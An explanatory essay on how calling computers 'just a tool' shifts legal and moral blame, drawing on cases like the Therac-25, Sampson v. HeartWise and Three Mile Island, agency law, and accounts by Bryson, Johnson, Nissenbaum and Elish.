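# "Just a tool": how a description of computers has moved blame, from billing machines to AI agents

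## What it means to call a computer a tool, and who can be blamed when it fails

Calling a computer "just a tool" implies that people are responsible for what it does. On this view, a payroll program, an autopilot or a chatbot should no more be blamed for a failure than a hammer for a broken window, because people built it, bought it and switched it on. Companies, judges, engineers and philosophers have all described computers this way, often after something went wrong, but for opposite purposes. A judge can call a bank's computer a tool to hold the bank responsible for what the computer did, while a software company can call its product a tool to shift responsibility to the customer who complained.

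The *tool view* is that a computer system is an instrument, and that people and organisations are therefore wholly responsible for what it does. The *agent framing* is the description of a system as something that decides or acts for itself. A person can describe a machine as an agent and still hold only humans responsible for what it does, though people often treat the two as opposites.

### From Lovelace to the agent framing

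The best-known early statement behind the tool view comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace was warning her readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, and she was not discussing blame. She also saw that a person can order a calculation without knowing the result. Anyone who knew the right series of operations could have the engine solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out. So even on her account the output could surprise the person who asked for it, and people tend to plead surprise when a computer does damage.

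If the machine originates nothing, as she said, then whatever it does began with a person. The further step is that this person should answer for it. (IBM later used a similar line to reassure its customers.) But the argument does not show which person that is. A designer, a purchasing manager and a clerk may all have contributed to the same output, and most disputes over the label are among them.

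In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) gives a lawyer's version of the agent framing. Herbosch argues that AI systems, unlike older software, can make decisions and take actions that nobody explicitly programmed and that neither developers nor deployers could entirely foresee. This weakens the link between what a person intended and what the system did, a link that much of injury law relies on.

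This does not mean that the machine is to blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, refer to a system's decisions and actions, but mark both words with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones. They point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and in their view it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Anyone assigning blame therefore has to look beyond the machine. Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, also firmly hold that humans are ultimately responsible. They then ask in what sense humans are responsible, and much of the confusion starts with that question.

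### Four things "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, which appears in *Hart on Responsibility*, to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning that it was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Arguments about computers tend to confuse four meanings of the word.

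A person may be responsible for a harm in the sense of having caused it. Porter and colleagues define a cause broadly, as any necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. Storms and programs can both be causes in this sense, so it can be true that a computer caused a harm without that settling who should pay for the damage.

*Deserving blame* takes more than helping to cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. Computers complicate all three. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes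 included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports, and the researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner concluded that it was hard to place the blame on any single person. One operator, who certainly helped cause the harm, testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, so it is much less clear whether she deserved blame.

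*Owing compensation* is a legal matter, and the person who owes it may not be the one who caused the harm or deserves blame for it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having contributed to it.

The remaining sense is *having to give an account*. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks the ability to explain oneself, by justification or excuse, is more basic than bearing the consequences. A man who is shoved into a bystander and can do nothing to stop it has nothing to justify, because he was only an object in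 what happened. On the tool view, a computer is always in that man's position.

In practice, someone can also pay for a failure without explaining it. A hospital, for example, can settle a claim in full and never say why its software failed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that finding someone to pay can excuse everyone else, whereas accountability applies to all the people involved.

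### The parties and the legal routes to them

The *maker* designs, trains or sells the system. The *deployer* is the organisation, such as a bank, hospital, airline or employer, that uses it on other people. The *operator* runs or supervises the system when it acts, as a pilot, driver or clerk does. A *user* gives it instructions for their own purposes, like someone typing to a chatbot. The injured person may be a user or an operator, but is often someone who never touched the machine. One company can fill several of these roles, as an airline does when it builds its own chatbot.

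An injured person or a prosecutor has several legal ways to hold someone responsible when a computer fails. The outlines below follow the common law, mainly as American courts apply it.

- Negligence can reach any party that was careless: the injured person must show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. For a doctor, as Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, explain, the test is generally what other specialists would have done.
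- Product liability reaches the maker, and it turns on whether a product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, with no need to prove carelessness. Many courts have refused to count software as a "product", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), though some recent rulings do.
- Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee. Somebody must have committed a wrong in the first place, and a program, which has no legal duties, cannot commit one.
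- Comparative fault is the rule by which a court divides the damages among the parties in percentages. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, for example, jurors weigh the fault of "each person", including people whom nobody has sued.
- Criminal intent is what prosecutors must usually prove on top of the forbidden act itself, in the form of intention, knowledge or recklessness. Many people who merely trusted a wrong output had no such state of mind, although some regulatory offences do not require it.

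### A tenfold overdose

An invented case shows how calling a computer a tool affects who pays when it fails. A patient needs 5 milligrams of a drug, but the hospital's dosing program recommends 50. A doctor signs the order, the patient suffers a lasting injury, and a jury sets the damages at $1,000,000.

Suppose that the vendor shipped the program without a check for absurd doses, that the hospital never tested it before switching it on, and that the doctor spent a few seconds on the order. The doctor has her own practice and is not the hospital's employee. A jury that weighs only each party's carelessness might put 50 percent of the fault on the vendor, 30 percent on the hospital and 20 percent on the doctor. Assume too that each pays only its own share.

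Now the patient argues, against the hospital, that the program is only a tool. A hospital is responsible for the instruments it uses to treat people, whether they are scales or software. If the court agrees, the hospital owes the full 800,000 dollars, including the vendor's 500,000, and has to pursue the vendor itself to recover that share. Its chances of recovering the money depend on the contract. Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals negotiate contracts in which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse.

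The vendor can also use this argument against the doctor, saying that the program is only a tool and prescribed nothing, and that it displayed a number which the doctor adopted. If the court agrees, the doctor takes on the vendor's 500,000 share and owes 700,000 in total for a few seconds' inattention. If the hospital had employed her, it would have been vicariously liable for her share too, but the court would still have found her at fault.

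The hospital does best by denying that the program is a tool. Its lawyers argue that the program arrived at 50 milligrams by itself, in a way that nobody at the hospital or the vendor could have foreseen. This is an *autonomy defence*, in which a defendant argues that the AI caused the harm instead. If jurors could assign fault to the program on the verdict form, they might give it the hospital's 30 percent and the vendor's 50 percent. The patient would then collect only 200,000 dollars, all of it from the doctor.

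| Argument the court accepts | Vendor pays | Hospital pays | Doctor pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the jury weighs carelessness | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Patient: it is the hospital's tool | 0 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Vendor: it is the doctor's tool | 0 | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| Hospital: the program did it | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 800,000 |

A court probably would not allow the division of fault in the bottom row, because a statute like Michigan's divides fault among persons, and a program is not a person. The hospital could achieve part of the same result by blaming "the vendor's program", since that amounts to blaming the vendor, even if the vendor is absent from the case. Where each party pays only its own share, the patient would receive 500,000 dollars less if the vendor were bankrupt.

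Some states have instead used joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the full amount owed by all the wrongdoers from any one of them. A Florida Senate report describes a case in which Disney was 1 percent at fault and the state's Supreme Court held it liable for 86 percent of the damages. Under such a rule, whether the hospital has any fault matters much more to the patient than the exact percentages.

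The top row probably overstates the patient's chances against the vendor. Mello and Guha studied 51 court decisions on physical injuries from software, inside and outside medicine. Plaintiffs struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect. They had to show how and why the program produced a wrong answer, not just that it did, which is hard when the system is opaque.

The vendor's argument also has a close counterpart in a real case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart evaluation after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran a set of tests under licence from HeartWise, and HeartWise staff entered the results into the company's software. The report marked his heart ultrasound "normal". Less than three weeks after a nurse went through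 the report with him, he collapsed and died of a congenital heart condition.

HeartWise, defending itself against his widow's negligence claim, called the program a "screening tool" and said that interpreting the results was the physicians' job. The claim against HeartWise failed. Mello and Guha attribute this partly to the licence, which left final decisions to the physicians. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (Black, Iliadis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation and advises AI developers that describing their products as an "adjunct" to medical judgement could reduce their legal risk. The widow's own experts also weakened the claim by declining to fault the program, and one said the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through a screening designed for people in their fifties.

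The label did not protect HeartWise completely either. Its brochure had told patients that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and the court sent a fraud claim over such statements back for further proceedings. It also sent back the negligence claim against the doctors, but only because they had never asked the lower court to dismiss it. The court did not decide whether the doctors should have caught the problem.

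### What people disagree about

The patient's argument against the hospital assumes that if a machine is called a tool, the firm that uses it is responsible for its errors, even those the hospital had no practical way of finding. A firm that bought the system in good faith may feel that this is too much to expect.

The vendor's argument against the doctor assumes that the person in charge can control the machine, or at least catch its mistakes. Porter and colleagues doubt that this is true of many clinicians, who work with the results of many design and purchasing decisions made by other people, sometimes in a culture that encourages deference to the software. The argument also depends on a distinction between advice and decisions. A number that a doctor checks against a textbook is advice, but it is less clear whether that word still applies when a busy ward accepts the number nearly every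 time.

Ranking systems raise a separate doubt about neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine influences what people see by presenting information in a particular order. The company that runs it may have chosen the ranking criteria even if it has no opinion about any single result.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control a machine's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. He called the result a *responsibility gap*. People who defend the view that computers are just tools have to explain who is responsible when a machine causes harm that nobody ordered, wanted or expected.

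The wording used to describe a failure may itself affect who is blamed. If one juror hears that "the program chose the dose" and another hears that "the doctor used a dosing tool", they may well blame different people for the same dose.

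## The case for the label: it keeps people answerable

People who defend the tool view often argue that blaming a machine gives an injured person nothing and changes nobody's behaviour, because a machine cannot pay damages or go to prison and fears neither. People and organisations can pay, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to take care. On this argument, calling the machine an agent gives them something else to blame, and calling it a tool protects victims by removing that excuse.

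### Machines as property

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should build, market and legally treat robots as property. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", since she thought a robot could serve without being a person. She defined a robot as any artificial thing that turns perception into action in the real world, including digital assistants that talk and programs that buy goods online. Her argument therefore covers today's AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user on their own.

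Bryson wanted people to assign responsibility for a robot's actions "as for any other tool". The operator is ordinarily at fault for any damage and gets the credit for any benefits. If poor manufacturing caused a malfunction, the manufacturer may be at fault, and the operator can sue. Nobody expects a cash machine or a dishwasher to be a moral agent, and she saw no technological reason to expect it of an autonomous gun.

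Her main reason is that people determine whatever a robot does, whether they set its goals directly, specify its intelligence, or specify how it will acquire that intelligence. Because she included machines that learn, a maker could not avoid responsibility by saying that the system had taught itself.

In a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, Bryson defines a moral agent as "something society holds responsible for the changes it effects". If that is right, nobody can find out whether a robot is a moral agent by examining it. A society would have to decide to treat it as one, and she argues against doing so because people would be abandoning or obscuring their own responsibility.

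Punishment would not work on such a machine either. Bryson points out that a robot minds frustration only if someone programs it to, and she wanted every robot's memory backed up and its body easy to replace. If a court ordered a robot destroyed, only its owner would lose anything.

She compared blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, for being "bad apples". Some of them may have been culpable, but she put ultimate responsibility on the chain of command that created the conditions they worked in. She also described an unstaffed railway station. It usually works well, and may sell tickets in more languages than a small staffed station would. But when a train misses its stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. She argued that such automation lowers what customers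 can expect of a company from what a reasonable person could do to what the machine can do, and that the company decides how much to spend on the machine.

The station is better evidence for keeping staff than for the label. The passengers trying to get to the airport would have been stranded whether people called the ticket machine a tool or an agent.

### Why surprise is no excuse

The philosopher Deborah Johnson reached a similar conclusion by asking what counts as an action. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, took five conditions from standard theories:

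1. There is an agent with beliefs, desires and, necessarily, an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

A computer can meet the last four conditions. Its internal state can produce a signal that turns off a life-support machine and harms a patient. Johnson thinks it fails the first, and she explains why with an example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Each has a gun within reach, but only John picks his up and shoots. John has an "intending to act" that Jack lacks, and Johnson traces it to human freedom.

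Some people reply that programs that learn are not fully determined either, so they might be free in some sense. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. Her answer only weakly supports her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because not knowing whether two things are alike does not show that they differ.

Her account of human responsibility does not depend on that conclusion. She describes a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, and no human being was involved when it exploded. But their intentions explain why it was there and why it went off under a child's weight. She then describes a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods as it goes, until neither its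 designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson argues that this changes nothing, because the program learns as someone programmed it to learn. She says designers and users who release things they do not fully understand are engaging in "risky behavior".

This is probably the best reply that defenders of the tool view can give to a defendant who says the harm surprised them. The question becomes whether the defendant should have released a program whose behaviour they could not foresee, rather than whether anyone foresaw this particular harm. Sometimes releasing it will have been a reasonable risk.

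Johnson would not say "just a tool", though. She holds that computer systems are "far from neutral", because designers build their own purposes into them, and she wants moral scrutiny to cover the designer, the artifact and the user together. A maker therefore cannot use her argument to put all the blame on the customer. She calls it "dangerous" to treat computers as independent moral agents because this disconnects their behaviour from the people who create and deploy them. It also encourages the belief that technology follows its own course, which discourages people from demanding better designs.

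### Objections to describing AI as a person

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. He was warning that people had created something that could take power away from them. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, called his statement wrong but typical of an increasingly dominant way of thinking. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and that regulates and reflects on its own conduct, and she holds that machines currently cannot do this. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that the agency people think they are handing to machines goes instead to whoever designs and controls them. She also rejects calling AI a "collaborator", since collaboration requires partners capable of comparable moral responsibility.

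Margaryan focuses mainly on who sets the goals and says little about who pays for damage. Her argument also rests on what machines "currently" lack, so it gets weaker as they gain abilities. Bryson's argument from authorship doesn't have this weakness, because a machine that plans well still has makers and owners.

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr objects to terms that attribute human qualities to software, such as "intelligent", "learning", "hallucinating", "companion" and "assistant". He knows of no tradition of calling industrial machines "strong", although they lift far more than people can. The magazine's introduction to his essay concludes that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. This is a prediction about how audiences react to words, so a list of terms cannot confirm it.

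Pope Leo XIV applied the argument to legal personhood, a status that would let an AI system hold rights and owe debts in its own name, as a company does. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested a version of this status for advanced robots. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October that machines are instruments and not persons. He warned that granting them legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". He also asked for independent supervision, ways to examine and challenge decisions about developing and using AI, and remedies for any damage. These requests go further than the label, because a victim who knows that some human is responsible still needs a court or a regulator that can make that human explain and pay.

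### The tool view in American law

American law adopted a version of this view for electronic commerce in the 1990s. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, makes electronic records and signatures valid. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without human review, but the drafters explained in an official comment that such an agent is a machine and a tool. As a general rule, they wrote, "the employer of a tool is responsible for the results", since the tool has no will of its own. "Employer" here means whoever uses the tool. If an online bookseller's website accepts an order, the bookseller has accepted it, even if no employee saw it.

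The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the American Law Institute's summary of the common law on people (agents) who act for others (principals). Courts often follow it but do not have to. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes a comment to section 1.04: a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

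DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, explains the rule in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for an employee's wrong by showing that the employee was on a "frolic", pursuing private business outside the job. DeMott rules out that argument for programs. If a program malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, agency law treats the user as it would if a typewriter or fax machine were faulty. In this respect the tool label is stricter on a company than the agent label would be.

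A company would usually still have to answer for its program even if the program counted as its legal agent rather than its tool. Dalley observes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law also keeps principals from escaping liability by acting through others. Bryson and the Pope fear a different arrangement, in which the machine is held responsible instead of the company.

Neither legal text makes users liable for every injury their programs cause. The Act covers transactions and leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place, so the bookseller might still be able to undo a sale at an absurd price. DeMott is writing about agency law, and an injured person may still have to prove carelessness. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning is using a tool, but may not be liable for negligence.

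The texts also rest on different reasons, which could matter as machines change. The Act's drafters relied on the tool's lack of will. They added that if AI came to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", courts could interpret the definition accordingly. The Restatement relies mainly on legal capacity: a program cannot hold rights or owe duties. Its notes cite a case in which a court treated a dog as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute. A dog has desires and aversions, but the law still treats it as an instrument. On that reasoning, a cleverer program would also remain an instrument until the law gave it rights and duties. However, the Restatement's drafters limited their remark on programs to those that exist "at present".

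Powell thinks the law should now recognize systems that can handle events nobody anticipated as persons in agency law. He argues that the Restatement's drafters had only simple automated programs in mind. Desai and Riedl (2026) disagree in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They write that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and that it makes little sense to manage software with the incentives and penalties that work on people. They would use agency law to identify harms to prevent, partly by limiting what an AI agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other companies' systems.

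Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, while people set those goals, the system's limits and where it runs. People can use the term without assuming that the system has intentions or moral responsibility.

### Which people?

The main objection is that "people are responsible" does not say which people, and the view's defenders give different answers. Bryson ordinarily holds the operator responsible for damage first, the Act's drafters start with whoever uses the program, and the introduction to Wasserziehr's essay starts with the creators. Johnson wants to examine designers and users together, and Leo XIV speaks of human responsibility in general. Bryson's answer also varies. In her comparison with Abu Ghraib, the privates were the closest equivalent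 to operators, but she looked for responsibility further up the chain of command.

The best reply is that the law already has rules for dividing liability among people, such as comparative fault and product liability, so the label does not have to settle this. After a car crash, a court can divide the damages among a driver, a repair shop and a manufacturer without asking whether the car is an agent. Bryson assumes something similar when she says the operator can sue the manufacturer.

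On this reading, the tool view only determines who can be held at fault, and it excludes the machine. That can matter a great deal to a victim. In the invented case of the tenfold overdose, the patient ended up 800,000 dollars short because the jury could assign fault to the dosing program. California's AB 316 now protects plaintiffs in a similar way by barring the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

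But most of these rules require proof of something, such as a careless act or a defect. Suppose that the vendor, the hospital and the doctor had all taken reasonable care, and that the patient's experts could not identify a flaw in the program. The patient might then receive nothing, even if everyone in court agreed that the program was a tool. To prevent that, a legislature or court would have to make somebody pay without proof of fault. Bryson and Johnson give a reason for such a rule, which is that people chose to build and use the machine, but their arguments do not establish whether the vendor or the hospital should pay.

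## The case against the label: it passes blame to the nearest person

Critics of the tool view agree that people should answer for what computers do, but they object that the phrase "just a tool" can suggest the wrong people. The person holding a tool normally controls it. The person using a computer system may be a nurse, a driver or a plant operator who had much less influence over the result than the people who designed, bought and installed the system.

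### Four barriers to accountability

Helen Nissenbaum's *Computing and Accountability* (1994; reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics*, 2007) gave an early account of how responsibility gets lost. It described four barriers to accountability, which she revisited in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). By accountability she meant that somebody steps forward to answer for a harm, like the boy in the back row who owns up to throwing a spitball.

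Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability *many hands*. People usually blame someone who both caused a harm and acted badly, but when an organisation builds a system, the person who caused the harm is often not the one who acted badly. The technicians were the most immediate human cause of the Therac-25 overdoses, but much of the evidence of poor practice concerned the manufacturer. Leveson and Turner called the overdoses "accidents" and said they did not wish to criticise the manufacturer. Nissenbaum objected that responding to complicated cases this way leads people to accept "agentless mishaps".

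*Bugs* become a barrier when people treat them as unavoidable. Nissenbaum compared two engineering disasters. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, tend to be excused by analysts because they had followed the best engineering knowledge of the day. Critics blame NASA for launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because NASA knew that the seals that failed were weak. If programmers say all software has bugs, every software failure looks as excusable as the bridge collapse, even when it was caused by a weakness someone knew about.

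A bank clerk who blames the computer for an error is using the *computer as scapegoat*. The excuse sounds plausible because the computer often is the most direct cause, and because it does work that people used to do, such as assessing loans. Nobody excuses a murderer by saying the bullet did the killing, but people readily attribute intentions to computers that they would never attribute to bullets.

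Nissenbaum's last barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software companies wanted strong property rights in their programs and as little responsibility for them as possible. Apple sold software "as is" under one licence, with purchasers "assuming the entire risk as to its quality and performance". The owner of a Doberman that escapes and bites a passer-by cannot normally disclaim liability in this way.

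These barriers can arise whether people describe a computer as an agent or as a tool. The clerk who blames the computer uses the agent description as an excuse. Under Apple's licence, the program was an ordinary purchase that customers used at their own risk, which is close to the "just a tool" defence without the phrase. Many hands and bugs can hide who is accountable even when everyone agrees that the computer is a tool. Nissenbaum did not want accountability to depend on whether computers "really decide, calculate, intend, and think".

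Nissenbaum and three colleagues later revised the list for machine learning, in which developers train a program on data instead of writing all its rules by hand. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022), they argue that all four barriers have become harder to overcome.

More people are now involved in building and running a system. One team may choose the data, another may train the model and a third may monitor it, and many developers start from a general-purpose model that a large technology company trained. If a lender adapts such a model and the result treats some applicants unfairly, the company can say that it never intended the model for lending, and the lender can say that the model already had the flaw when it arrived.

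Developers now also promise a level of accuracy that allows for errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer-detection system that is 94 percent accurate. Among 1,000 patients, it would probably be wrong about 60, and the engineers could tell each of them that the system had performed as expected, even though people decided that 94 percent was good enough. If a patient rejects the error rate as an explanation, the engineers can call her result a bug, and if she rejects that, they can return to the error rate.

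Developers can also blame chance when a tumour detector misses a tumour, because changing the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well the detector works. But the developers chose which version to release. Companies now also cite trade secrets when they refuse to let independent auditors examine the systems they own.

The most relevant addition is what Cooper and colleagues call "the human user as scapegoat". A maker says the user misused the system, which draws attention away from a confusing interface or misleading claims about what the system can do. Their example is Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driver-assistance feature.

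They do not think the barriers are permanent. Many computer scientists treated unfairness as a problem they were expected to fix, though they could have dismissed unfair results as a bug or a fact about statistics.

### The moral crumple zone

Nissenbaum's barriers help explain why nobody accepts responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes who may get the blame instead. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who protects a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

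Elish developed the idea from earlier work with Tim Hwang on the history of aviation autopilots. Designers automate most of a task and leave a person to supervise and take over in an emergency. That person gets less practice and may see only part of what the system is doing, but remains formally responsible. After an accident, the operator's last action is easy to identify and describe, so reporters and officials concentrate on it. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to plan it.

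One of her main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not display the water level directly, and a misleading reading made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but had kept the reactor running.

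Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish argues that the operators received attention out of proportion to the control they had, though she does not claim that they were blameless.

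She expects moral crumple zones to appear soon after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have worked out the causes. The operator must be able, or seem able, to see that something is wrong, but lack the information, authority or preparation to fix it. The machine must also appear to have worked as designed. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, whose overdoses came to light slowly. The technicians could not see the fault, and the *New York Times* blamed a "computer mistake" in a headline.

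This idea would be weaker if reporters and investigators mainly blamed designers or managers in a series of publicised accidents that met these conditions. Evidence that the operators had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm would also count against it, because then it would be fair to blame them. Elish chose a few well-known accidents and did not count cases systematically, so her work shows that the pattern occurs, but not how often. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than about who paid damages.

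The pattern can also occur without anyone calling the machine a tool. Elish observes that people in aviation treat automation as superior to humans until something goes wrong, and then treat the humans as superior. A company can benefit from both attitudes by selling a system on the claim that it outperforms people, then describing it after an accident as equipment that a person was supposed to control.

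### Agency laundering

People sometimes avoid explaining their own choices by bringing in a machine or another person. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to criminals hiding illegal cash among the takings of a legitimate business. On their definition, people launder their agency when they are morally responsible for an outcome, give a process, person or organisation a causal part in it, and credit that process, person or organisation with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This must also obscure how much they themselves caused, and as a result they must fail to account properly for what happened.

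Their first example, which involves no computer, is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject but fears her colleagues' anger. She appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. But a head who appoints a committee because she believes in democratic decisions is not laundering her agency, even if she can predict the vote. She has to explain only her decision to appoint the committee.

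Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Facebook. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could target a category of users called "Jew hater". When the reporters tried to buy an advertisement, Facebook's system classed the audience, about 2,200 people, as too small and suggested adding other categories. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". The philosophers accept that this was no doubt true but consider it an inadequate account, because Facebook had chosen to sell advertising with very little human oversight and profited from doing so.

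Facebook's case is a weaker example than the department head's. She knew what the committee would do, while Facebook apparently did not know what its system would suggest, and the company promised to address the problem. Rubel and colleagues reply that Facebook laundered whatever degree of agency it had. That makes the definition broad enough to cover carelessness followed by a poor explanation, which many people would not call laundering.

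Rubel and colleagues do not call everything they might dislike agency laundering. Uber's app reminded drivers that they were close to an earnings goal, to keep them working. Critics called this manipulative, but Rubel and colleagues do not think it qualifies, because Uber was open about what it was doing. They do think the term fits messages that encouraged drivers to work when the app predicted higher "surge" fares, which were not guaranteed. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the system that raised fares when demand was high, and it used the system's predictions to get drivers to work.

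Kalanick presented the software almost as a measuring instrument, one that only measures an outcome set by the market. That description treats the software as neutral, and philosophers disagree about whether technology can be neutral.

### Is technology neutral?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the assumption that computers are ethically neutral as another barrier to responsibility. People who assume this tend to overlook the choice of whether to use a technology and which one to use.

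Langdon Winner made the best-known argument against neutrality in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He argued that a design can settle a social question before anyone uses it. In his most famous example, the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses could not pass under them. This kept out poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on buses, without anyone having to turn them away.

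The story may not be true. Woolgar and Cooper grouped it with "urban legends" in the title of a 1999 paper. Winner's argument does not depend on it, because he also described a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms and put many farm workers out of work. Nobody had to intend this or misuse the machine for it to happen.

Philosophers seldom defend the opposite view explicitly. Heyndels identifies Joseph Pitt as a clear exception, and the title of Pitt's defence (2014) comes from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Pitt argues that values belong to people. He asks where in a bridge a value could be found, since the bridge and its plans show only the structure. Many people with different aims also contribute to any large project, so it is unclear whose values the finished object would contain.

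This is a good objection to calling a bridge racist. It is less effective against the claim that a low bridge stops buses whatever its designer wanted, which is enough to make the designer's choice matter. Pitt's view also doesn't excuse makers, because if all values belong to people, some belong to the people who designed the object. However, the philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, notes that neutrality seems to absolve inventors of responsibility for the bad effects of their creations.

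### Is the phrase to blame, or the people who misuse it?

Defenders of the tool view can reply to the critics' other examples in much the same way. If the head flies off a new hammer and injures someone, the manufacturer may be liable, even though a hammer is just a tool. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) accepts that design choices are political and still maintains that people can and must hold a system's creators, operators and controllers accountable. Defenders can therefore argue that a vendor who says "it's just a tool, so blame the user" describes the system correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about who is responsible.

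Critics answer that makers do draw that conclusion. They add that the law does not reliably correct them, because of licences like Apple's and many courts' reluctance to treat software as a product. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that when something goes wrong, people would then probably blame the user instead of weak safeguards. They make a similar complaint about OpenAI's notice asking ChatGPT users to check important information. They concede that users bear some responsibility, and that lawyers who cited false AI-generated information in court deserved their penalties. Altman was describing a policy, not contesting a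 claim, so his remark does not show that the word "tool" has cost an injured person any money.

The critics' better answer concerns software that works correctly. Donald Gotterbarn, in an essay in Weckert's anthology, describes a programmer whose program moved a large X-ray device up and down a pole, accurately to every position. A technician told a patient to get off the table, then set the device to table-top height. The patient had not heard, and the device crushed the patient to death. Gotterbarn thinks the programmer had treated the job as a puzzle, and that someone who considered how people would use the machine might have required an extra confirmation before it came down that far.

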